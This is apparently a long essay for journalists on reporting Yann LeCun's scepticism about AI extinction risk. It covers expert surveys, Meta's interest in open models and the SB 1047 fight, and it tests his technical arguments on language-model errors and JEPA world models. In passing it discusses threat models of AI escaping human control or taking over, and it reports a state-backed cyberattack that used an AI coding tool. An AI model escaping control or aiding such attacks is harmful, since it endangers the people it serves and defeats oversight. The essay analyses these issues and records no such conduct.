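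LeCun's doubts about today's methods are much more widely shared than his view that extinction isn't worth worrying about. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do anything people can. A reporter who quotes LeCun on the limits of language models is therefore quoting a common opinion, or at least one that was common when AAAI asked.

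AI researchers may also be the wrong people to count. Grace and colleagues point out that they are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite a 2022 study that also surveyed 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. The lower estimate favours LeCun somewhat, though a good record on elections and wars may not carry over to a technology with no precedent.

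*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts it surveyed who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or worried people may go and learn about it. Either way, the finding is a poor reason to discount LeCun, who has argued about the subject in public for years.

### What audiences make of a disagreement

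In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler reported experiments suggesting that printing how many experts take each side next to their quotations isn't enough to fix false balance. He gave participants a full count of how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read comments from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the count, and they were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

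Koehler's experiment did not cover AI extinction, and nobody seems to have repeated it on that issue. The best-known evidence about audiences comes from the Munk Debate of June 2023, where Bengio and Max Tegmark argued before a Canadian audience for the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to the online post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 33% disagreed.

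The organizers, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy recorded a gain of 4% for LeCun and Mitchell. They won because the debate's rules give victory to the side that gains votes. A reporter who wrote that LeCun "won" would be correct but would probably mislead readers, since nearly two thirds of the audience still disagreed with him.

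The vote is weak evidence of LeCun's persuasiveness because nobody can separate his effect from Mitchell's, and there was no comparison group. A net change of 3 points could be the result of larger shifts in both directions. The side that started with two thirds of the room also had more people to lose.

People who go to such events aren't typical, either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from Grace's. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered the original question. Such a worried audience may react to LeCun quite differently from ordinary newspaper readers.

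### Skeptics who disagree with LeCun

Counting skeptics also hides how little some of them have in common. Gary Marcus rejects the claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but for reasons LeCun doesn't usually give. In his September 2026 post, Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he doesn't believe they are trying to take over now or will be anytime soon. His main objection is that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need some way to kill every last person, and he has never seen anyone explain how it would do that "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks people who predict extinction underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

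LeCun objects to an earlier step in the argument, because he thinks people can build machines that won't try to take over. If he is wrong, Marcus's argument still stands, since a machine could escape human control without managing to kill everyone. But Marcus's argument is less reassuring about a permanent loss of control.

Marcus also trusts the companies much less than LeCun does. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are dangerous, and that a decade of talk about doom has made them richer by attracting investors. He told Fox Business in October that AI will cost lives and that letting the industry regulate itself isn't enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He had earlier told the Taipei Times (2023) that AI-driven market manipulation, blamed on the wrong country, might escalate into nuclear war, but when it came to extinction he said,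 "I don't know."

A reader who only hears from LeCun could easily conclude that doubting extinction risk means trusting the engineers. Quoting only Marcus instead would create a different misunderstanding. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he called a journalist's near-exclusive focus on him misleading. O'Donovan and colleagues represent another kind of doubt. They think researchers mostly regard AI as a "normal" technology whose harms depend on how people use it, and they would rather policymakers worked on those harms than speculated about future ones.

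### One paragraph in proportion

Most extinction stories have room for only a paragraph of this. Koehler's results suggest that a reporter should be wary of following a vivid warning with an equally vivid put-down and relying on a percentage to repair the impression. It is probably better to paraphrase LeCun's reason and put him on a scale with other researchers. The survey figures need their dates and response rates, and "most scientists" should go unless the reporter can say what most scientists were asked. If the story has just given Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, the next paragraph could read:

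Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now chairs the AI company AMI Labs, thinks the chance that AI will cause human extinction is close to zero because he believes people can design advanced AI to stay under their control. Other researchers' estimates vary widely. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them to suppose that machines will one day outdo people at every task. About 42% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Some who doubt that AI will kill everyone, such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, still consider the companies building it dangerous.

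## Telling readers about his employer and his stake in open models

Journalists' rules on describing a source require less than many readers would expect. When LeCun became the usual skeptic, the BBC's rule dated from 2019. Producers couldn't assume that contributors from outside groups were unbiased, and where relevant they had to give the audience "appropriate information about their affiliations, funding and particular viewpoints", according to DeSmog's *BBC Updates Editorial Guidelines to Improve Scrutiny of Thinktank Pundits* (2019). The 2019 version added think tanks after reporters complained that lobbyists were appearing as independent experts. Petley (2024), in *The Real BBC ‘Impartiality Crisis’ Is Its Constant Platforming of Hard Right*, quotes a later draft that applied the same standard to "individual researchers, journalists, scientists or other experts".

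The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) tells American reporters to identify sources clearly so that readers can judge their reliability and motives. Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, is vaguer about motives. It tells reporters to give as much context as they can about any source, but its advice to weigh a source's motive comes in a sentence about unnamed sources.

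The words "Meta's chief AI scientist" satisfy most of this. But readers can infer a motive from a job title only if they know what the employer wants. In 2023 most people knew Meta as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and few could have said what it wanted from AI regulation. The Online News Association's *Sources*, a guide to judging and attributing sources, asks journalists to make clear "what motivations your sources may have". For LeCun, that takes another sentence or two.

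### What Meta gained by giving its models away

LeCun had seen Meta initially resist releasing its AI because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity, Fast Company Middle East reported. Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online in November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. It withdrew the model when researchers found it making up journals, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*.

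GZERO Media reported that Zuckerberg came round to LeCun's view on open models partly because Meta needed to attract researchers and investors. In February 2023 the company offered LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. That July, Meta released Llama 2 free for commercial use, though the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's biggest competitors, to ask permission.

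Giving away an expensive model costs Meta less than it would cost OpenAI, because Meta makes its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* compared the plan to Android, the phone software that Google gives away. If most developers built on Llama, Meta could sell them additional services and would benefit from a shared standard. Zuckerberg told investors much the same in February 2024, adding that openness helped with hiring. LeCun had already described a shared standard to the Senate in September 2023, but as a benefit to the public. An open model "creates an industry standard", he testified, "much like the model of the Internet in 1992", though he didn't mention that the standard might belong to Meta.

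Rules based on extinction risk could have blocked this plan. If a government accepts that a capable enough model might escape human control, or help somebody kill a great many people, it will probably want developers to test each model before release, be able to switch it off, and answer for the damage it does. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts and shut the model down. Once a company has published the weights, it can do none of this, because the copies run on other people's machines. A rule that was only expensive for OpenAI might have made open release impossible for Meta, even if it contained nothing about open models.

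So Meta had a reason to want people to find the extinction argument unconvincing, and the public statements of its policy chief, Nick Clegg, were consistent with that interest. In July 2023 he called language models "quite stupid", as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. Just before that November's AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, he warned against premature regulation and compared fears about AI to old panics about video games and the bicycle, according to Fortune (2023).

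LeCun told the Senate that his work at Meta didn't involve developing products or policies. In the same testimony he said he advised the company on AI strategy, and he argued for openness as something "we believe" in at Meta. He also had a reputation to protect, since the strategy was partly his idea. Perrigo, who interviewed him for TIME, wrote that Meta had committed itself to open source under LeCun's "spiritual leadership".

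### His case for openness

One of LeCun's two main reasons for releasing models openly is that many people can then look for faults in them. He told the Senate that openness lets far more researchers and businesses test the best systems, so that an open community can find weaknesses and fix them in public. Most of the internet already runs on openly developed software, including the Linux operating system.

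The comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can read the faulty lines, fix them and share the correction with everyone. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and releasing a corrected version doesn't remove the old copies, which anyone who prefers the fault can keep using. But outsiders find faults in open models by experimenting on them, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

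His other reason is about power, and he seems to care about it more. He expects people to stop using search engines and get nearly all their information through AI assistants. If a few companies in the United States and China control those assistants, he thinks, they will have far too much influence over culture and democracy. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote in a post that The Decoder reported. He wants open platforms that people around the world improve together, as they do Wikipedia. Someone could share this fear and still believe in extinction risk, but they would then have to weigh the two dangers against each other.

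In its 2023 interview with LeCun, TIME raised the safety objection by quoting a Stanford researcher who had compared open release to making "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store". LeCun replied that open generative models had been around for several years without the mass disinformation, cyberattacks or engineered germs that people had predicted. That was a fair point about the models of 2023, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones, and the company can't undo a release that turns out to be a mistake.

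He said society tolerates some misuse of the printing press and the internet because the benefits are so large, but conceded that for people who think the risk from AI is existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He called that a big jump and said current systems posed no such risk. His support for open release therefore depends on his being right about extinction, at least for the most capable models. He also told the Senate that not every model "can or should be open sourced", but didn't say which ones he would withhold.

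### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research would entrench the big technology companies. He said some of them had a "superiority complex" and believed that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control over its regulators. LeCun was accusing the leading laboratories of frightening governments into rules that smaller or more open competitors couldn't meet.

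He opposes regulating research and the underlying models, but he isn't against all regulation. In June he had told the BBC that each use of AI needed its own rules, with different ones for AI in cars and AI that reads medical scans.

At the end of October he named names. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported that he had accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". (The Decoder's account of the dispute has Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei.)

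Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out, and Altman had supported government licences for makers of the most advanced models. But LeCun's employer, Meta, was far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic and could easily have afforded the paperwork. The rules threatened Meta mainly because it had chosen to publish its models' weights.

A California bill soon tested the theory. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care that it didn't help cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

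LeCun campaigned against the bill on X. He argued that if developers were liable for what other people did with their technology, they would stop developing it and would certainly stop distributing open models. Meta also opposed the bill, while Hinton and Bengio supported it.

His worry about liability was reasonable, because a company deciding whether to publish a model would have had to consider what strangers might turn it into. But legislators had softened the bill by the time it passed in August. The shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled, and a developer was no longer responsible for a version that somebody else had spent more than $10 million modifying. Meta's largest model that summer, Llama 3.1, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the bill's threshold. The bill would not have covered any Llama model then in existence, though it probably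 would have covered their successors.

OpenAI and Google opposed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, which they should have liked if, as LeCun charged, the leading laboratories were using fear to get regulation. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said without much enthusiasm that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and perhaps hoped to have more influence over them, so the episode doesn't clear anyone of lobbying. But it suggests that the three executives LeCun had grouped together weren't pursuing a common plan.

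### What fifteen stories told their readers

Readers needed only a little of this background. Fifteen stories from 2023 and 2024 that brought LeCun into the argument about extinction give some indication of how much they got. I picked the stories by hand, and several retell the same few interviews, so the totals can't be taken as rates for the press as a whole.

Two of the reports, by Roose in the New York Times and by the BBC, cover the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. Five more come from the week of 13 June, when LeCun spoke to invited reporters in Paris. The BBC ran a story, which 21st Century Chronicle reprinted. Taylor wrote one for Fortune, and Mogg wrote *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown* for Digital Trends. NDTV published *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* (2023), and TechSpot wrote its own story.

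The sample also includes interviews by TIME and the Financial Times, two articles based on the Financial Times interview (one by Gizmodo and Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans*, 2023), and The Decoder's report on LeCun's posts. A second TechSpot story, PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, and 80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* complete the sample. All three retell the interview he gave the Wall Street Journal in October 2024.

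A story gets a "yes" for open models if it mentions that Meta or LeCun favours releasing them. It gets a "yes" in the last column if either the writer or LeCun connects LeCun's opinions to his job or Meta's business.

| Story | Names Meta | Names Meta as host of the June event | Mentions open models | Links the interest to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roose, New York Times, May 2023 | Yes | n/a | No | No |
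| BBC, May 2023 | Yes | n/a | No | No |
| BBC, June 2023, in 21st Century Chronicle | Yes | No | No | No |
| Taylor, Fortune, June 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mogg, Digital Trends, June 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NDTV, June 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| TechSpot, June 2023 | Yes | No | No | No |
| TIME, 2023 | Yes | n/a | Yes | Yes |
| Financial Times, October 2023 | Yes | n/a | Yes | No |
| Gizmodo, October 2023 | Yes | n/a | No | Yes |
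| Business Insider, October 2023 | Yes | n/a | No | No |
| The Decoder, autumn 2023 | Yes | n/a | Yes | Yes |
| TechSpot, October 2024 | Yes | n/a | No | No |
| PC Gamer, October 2024 | Yes | n/a | No | Yes |
| 80 Level, October 2024 | Yes | n/a | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **15 of 15** | **1 of 5** | **3 of 15** | **5 of 15** |

All fifteen name Meta as his employer. The BBC came closest to playing this down in May, when it introduced him as an NYU professor "who also works at Meta".

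Only Mogg told readers that Meta had held the Paris event. The BBC called it "an event for invited press", Taylor called it a press event in Paris, and NDTV and TechSpot didn't mention an event. A company that holds a press event chooses the speaker, the guests and the day. Verdict noted that LeCun was responsible for the architecture behind AI tools that Meta had just announced. This didn't make his opinion of extinction risk less sincere, but readers might have wanted to know that he gave it while the company was seeking publicity.

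Four of the five June stories quoted LeCun's warning at the event against keeping AI research "under lock and key". None of the four mentioned that Meta had released LLaMA less than four months earlier and was about to release its successor, so what was partly a defence of his employer's strategy read like a general remark about scientific freedom.

The Financial Times did much better. It explained that Meta had broken with Google and OpenAI by championing open models, and that critics thought this would help people planning cyberattacks or bioterrorism. It left readers to connect this to his opinion on extinction, so it gets a "no" in the last column. Business Insider and Gizmodo dropped the passage about open models when they retold the story. Business Insider also left out his argument about regulation, so its readers saw only a scientist explaining that the idea of killer robots comes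 from films.

Two of the five links are judgement calls, and a stricter standard would reduce the total to three. Gizmodo's link is mostly in its headline, where "Don't Regulate Us" presents his argument as a plea from the company. In TIME, LeCun made the link himself when the interviewer asked about his controversial opinions in general. "There's no question working at Meta colors my opinion, to some extent," he said, adding that it also let him see that the company's motives weren't the ones people imagined.

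### "Skin in the AI game"

PC Gamer weighed LeCun's interest more openly than any other outlet in the sample. Its headline quoted his dismissal of the threat, then added that a company with "so much skin in the AI game" could be expected to take that attitude. 80 Level similarly complained about his "vested financial interest in the advancement of AI" and mentioned that he had praised the technology for making Meta money.

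PC Gamer and 80 Level deserve credit for raising the subject, but a general interest in AI's success can't explain why LeCun disagreed with the leaders of other AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had at least as much at stake in AI as Meta did, yet their chief executives had signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, while LeCun said there was no danger. Meta's open models can at least help explain the difference, but neither publication mentioned them.

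LeCun's other opinions don't fit the simple story either. In the interview that PC Gamer was reporting, he said that today's AI is dumber than a cat, which does little to promote it. He had told TIME that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to real intelligence, while Meta was spending heavily on them. Gizmodo gave this a self-interested explanation as well, because regulators have less reason to worry about a stupid machine. But if praising and belittling the product both count as signs of bias, the accusation of bias explains very little.

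Only The Decoder, of the fifteen, set out what Meta might gain from open models and asked whether those gains explained LeCun's statements. It concluded that they didn't, because he is eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started the strategy himself. That is a little too generous. People can be sincere and still drift towards opinions that suit them, and the Center for News Literacy warns students that a source with a personal interest "may not even know" how it affects their perceptions. Meta also decides which of its scientists to put in front of reporters, and a company with hundreds of researchers can find one who sincerely believes what it would like the public to hear.

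### The same test for those who warn

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also had interests at stake when they signed the extinction statement. Their companies made money from models whose weights they kept private. Licences would have been easier for them to obtain than for a start-up, and might have ruled out Meta's approach. Warning that a product could end the world also implies that it is very powerful, which may appeal to investors. But such warnings also invite regulation and lawsuits, and make it harder for a company to justify continuing to build the product.

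Five of the fifteen stories (by Roose, the BBC in May, Taylor, TechSpot in June and Business Insider) report a warning from at least one of these three executives. All five name the executive's company, but none points out that the company might benefit from the rules such warnings encourage. Roose came nearest. He remarked on the "unusual position" of people racing to build a technology they considered gravely dangerous, and he reported Altman's support for licences, but he didn't say whom licences would favour.

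The press doesn't seem to have treated LeCun unfairly, at least in this small sample. Reporters named everyone's employer and mostly added nothing more. If anything, the three specialist sites that questioned his motives in the autumn of 2023 and 2024 were harder on him than the news reports were on the chief executives. A second Gizmodo piece, *Meta's AI guy*, was an exception. It suggested that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were exaggerating the threat to get the laws they wanted, while Meta played it down to avoid any laws at all.

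The test applies to campaigners as well. The political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. In 2024 critics pointed out that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained from the bill. He said he would give up his stake. Hinton's warnings are harder to attribute to financial interest, because he left a well-paid job before he began issuing them.

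A reporter can disclose both LeCun's and Altman's stakes in about a sentence each. For a story set in 2023, LeCun's might be: "Meta, where LeCun is chief AI scientist, gives its models away, and some of the rules proposed to prevent extinction could stop it from doing so." Altman's might be: "OpenAI sells access to models it keeps private, and the licences Altman supports could make it harder for others to compete." Neither sentence accuses anyone of lying, and together they help readers follow the argument.

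### Checking an interested claim

When a speaker benefits from making a claim, their word is weaker evidence for it, because they may make the claim whether or not it is true. That doesn't show the claim is false. LeCun's salary would be a serious problem if his only argument were that a Turing Award winner isn't worried, but it has no bearing on reasons that other people can examine for themselves. For example, they can check whether open models had caused mass disinformation by 2023 without relying on his word.

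LeCun himself ignored this distinction in November 2025. Anthropic had reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organizations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said on X that AI would destroy us if the government didn't make regulation a priority. LeCun, then in his last weeks at Meta, told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture. He wrote that they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that open models would be regulated out of existence.

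Anthropic did have an interest, and Murphy should have kept it in mind. But LeCun gave no reason to think that the attack hadn't happened as Anthropic described it. Some security researchers more usefully complained that the report lacked the technical details others would need to confirm it. The incident is also an awkward example in an argument over open models, because Claude is closed. Keeping the weights private hadn't prevented the attack, which helps LeCun's case a little. But it had allowed Anthropic to notice the attack and ban the accounts, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model.

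Reporters can check LeCun's claims about extinction in three ways. They can ask someone without a stake. On 30 May 2023, the BBC followed his tweet with the view of Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also thought current AI was nowhere near capable enough to be that dangerous. They can find out whether he held an opinion before it was useful to Meta. On openness he apparently did, since he had to talk Zuckerberg into it. And they can see whether his opinion changed after he left Meta. In May 2026, after he had left, Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he still considered extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive". His Meta salary can't have been the whole explanation for his view, although by then he had his own AI company.

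## Explaining his argument about the limits of language models

In October 2024, LeCun told the Wall Street Journal why he thinks today's AI is dumber than a cat. He said cats have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning, while even the most advanced AI systems, including Meta's, have none of these. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* and Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?* (2024) both reprinted the passage.

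A chatbot can do many things that a cat can't. LeCun put the point more carefully a week later at Columbia University. Currin reported him as saying that language models can pass the bar exam but can't do simple practical things that a child can. He thinks fluent language impresses people more than it should, because in humans it comes with all the other abilities.

### What the cat has

A cat about to jump onto a shelf has to predict where the jump will take it. LeCun calls the ability to predict what a series of actions will lead to a "world model". Cats learn theirs by watching and trying things. He doubts that a system can learn one from text, because people rarely write down what everybody can see.

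In his lectures he supports this with a calculation. A large language model trains on roughly 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, the child has also taken in about 10^14 bytes. Yet the child understands physical objects far better than the model does.

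Two objections weaken the calculation. Most of what a child sees in one second is nearly identical to the second before, so a byte of vision holds much less new information than a byte of text. People born blind also learn how objects behave without seeing them. LeCun answers the first objection by saying that repetition helps, because a system can learn to predict only what follows a pattern.

His complaint about memory is that a language model's weights stop changing when training ends. After that, the model can take in new information only through its context, the text it can read at once, so anything a user tells it in one conversation is missing from the next. Developers now work around this by letting models write notes to files and read them back later. These notes serve many of the same purposes as memory, though they may not be what LeCun means by the term.

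On reasoning, he objects that a language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, however hard the question, whereas people can stop and think. But developers have since trained "thinking" models, which write out long working notes before they answer and so use more computation on harder problems. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, a month before the cat interview.

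To LeCun, planning means considering several courses of action, predicting where each leads and picking the best. A language model can write a plan, but he thinks it mostly imitates plans in its training data and doesn't work out the consequences.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a machine with all four abilities. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. An actor module proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results so that the actor can search for better actions. The paper is dated June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, so LeCun didn't come up with these requirements to play down its success.

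### Why he expected long answers to go wrong

LeCun also presented a mathematical argument against language models at a debate at New York University in March 2023. He calls these models "autoregressive" because they write one word or word fragment at a time.

Suppose each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, and that an answer that has gone wrong can't recover. Then the chance that an answer of *n* words is still acceptable at the end is

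P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If *e*, the chance of an error at each word, is 1%, a 100-word answer stays right about 37% of the time and a 1,000-word answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every word is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model can't fix them.

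Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute that every word carries an equal risk of error. They cite research finding that only about 9% of the words and word fragments in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Most of the rest follow from grammar and from what the writer has just said. As an illustration, if only 90 words out of 1,000 could ruin an answer, and each had a 1% chance of doing so, the answer would survive about 40% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured how many words are important, and the error rates for those words and the rest, together on one test.

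Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge or plan of their own, so the test measured only whether they could repeat an easy step many times without a mistake.

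In models that answered without working notes, errors were not independent and became more frequent as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers varied the number of wrong totals in the earlier part of the conversation. The more mistakes a model's past answers contained, the more new ones it made, even if the model was very large. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than they would if they were independent. LeCun's formula was therefore too optimistic for these models.

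Thinking models did much better. In the running-total test, Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate after a history full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could do in one go while getting the final total right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, without working notes, couldn't get past six. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and could not be corrected, it would be making about one mistake every 10,000 steps. But adding up numbers is much simpler than most real work, and the researchers warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on such work.

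Some researchers still share LeCun's worry about whether language models can repair their mistakes. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) calls the inability to roll back an early mistake the main structural weakness of these models. A model can't delete a word it has already produced, but it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it. If it does this in its working notes, the user may never see the mistake. A model that writes software can also run the program to check whether it works.

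Even if all of LeCun's assumptions held, small improvements in accuracy would let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, and at 99.99%, about 6,900.

### Predicting a summary instead of every pixel

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. If a model predicts a video of a ball rolling across a lawn pixel by pixel, it has to predict the position of every blade of grass. It can't do this, and the attempt wastes much of its capacity. A JEPA has an encoder, a network that turns each piece of video into a list of numbers summarizing it, and a predictor, which predicts the summary of a missing or future piece. The summary can leave out the grass and keep the path of the ball.

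This training can fail if the encoder gives every video the same summary, because the predictor would then always be right and the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, takes the correct summaries from a second encoder, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the first one's.

The V-JEPA 2 team trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video with parts of the picture hidden. They then froze it and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video to predict how the encoder's summary of the video changes when the arm moves.

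To use the arm, they gave the system a photograph of the result they wanted. The system tried 800 possible movements in its world model and kept those whose predicted results looked most like the photograph. It then generated 800 more like the best ones, and went through ten such rounds before moving the arm. After each movement, it looked again and made a new plan.

The team tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The arm always reached the right place. V-JEPA 2 grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations. It moved a cup to a new position in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%, compared with 15% and 10% for Octo. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while a rival system that plans by generating video took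 four minutes. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, cites that speed as an advantage of LeCun's approach.

V-JEPA 2 also had serious limits. The researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. For tasks that involved moving an object to a new position, they supplied photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final result. They also reported that predictions became less accurate the further ahead the system looked, because each prediction builds on the last. LeCun's design therefore accumulates errors in a similar way to the language models he criticizes for it.

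In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues scaled up the approach in *RoboJEPA*. LeCun had left Meta by then and isn't an author, but the work comes from FAIR, the Meta laboratory he founded, and uses an encoder he helped develop. The team trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computing power, so they could forecast how good a larger model would be. Some abilities appeared only at large scale. In simulation, for example, models needed about a hundred times as much computation to push an object towards a target as to make simple arm movements.

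Given only one photograph of the final result, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped an object in 67% of attempts on a real arm, lifted it in 50% and moved it to a new place in 27%. π0.5, a competing model that takes instructions in words, managed 5%, 0% and 53%. The two models were also trained differently, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. RoboJEPA is good evidence that world models, LeCun's alternative to language models, improve with scale, but they aren't as clever as a cat either.

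LeCun's other recent work compares the two approaches more directly. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (late October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun asked whether models trained on different kinds of data, such as pictures and text, come to represent the world in the same way. They proved that separate JEPAs will do so if each training example pairs two observations of the same scene. In their experiments, a text JEPA with 109 million parameters matched the representations of leading image models more closely than any language model they tried, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

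The headline of Cadot (2026), *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, presented the experiment as possible proof that a language model's size doesn't determine its quality, and the article quoted an AI influencer's post saying LeCun "was right". The experiment shows less than that, because it measured whether texts that one model treats as similar go with pictures that another model treats as similar. A small model can beat a larger one on this measure and still be unable to answer a question or write a program.

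### How his predictions have done

LeCun has been making claims about language models long enough that reporters can check some of them. Many describe the systems that existed at the time, so a claim may be outdated even if it was right when he made it.

| Date | Claim | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text will ever learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Failed |
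| March 2023 | Errors doom long answers unless somebody redesigns language models | Failed |
| March 2023 | In five years nobody "in their right mind" will use autoregressive models | Not due until 2028, but looks very unlikely |
| January 2024 | Language models can't plan towards a goal or reason for long | Largely fair then, out of date now |
| October 2024 | Language models only regurgitate what they learned in training | Failed, at least in mathematics |
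| October 2024 | No car has level-5 automation | Stands |
| October 2024 | Today's main approach won't lead to human-level AI | Open |
| October 2024 | Human-level AI could easily take decades | Too vague to score |
| October 2026 | The next breakthrough in AI won't come from language models | Too vague to score |

LeCun's clearest failed prediction came on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, when he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object resting on it, because no text explains this. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner pointed out in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could easily reason about such things a year later. LeCun could reply that answering in words isn't the same as understanding, but his prediction was about what a model could learn from text.

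The error argument failed more gradually. The evaluator METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. If a 27-hour task involves one important decision a minute, a model that can't repair its mistakes has to get about 2,300 decisions right for each one it gets wrong to succeed half the time. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the longest ones have answers that a computer can check, so models may do worse at messier work. Thinking models still produce one word at a time, which LeCun said doomed language models. This weakens a possible defense of his argument, that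 thinking models are the redesign he asked for.

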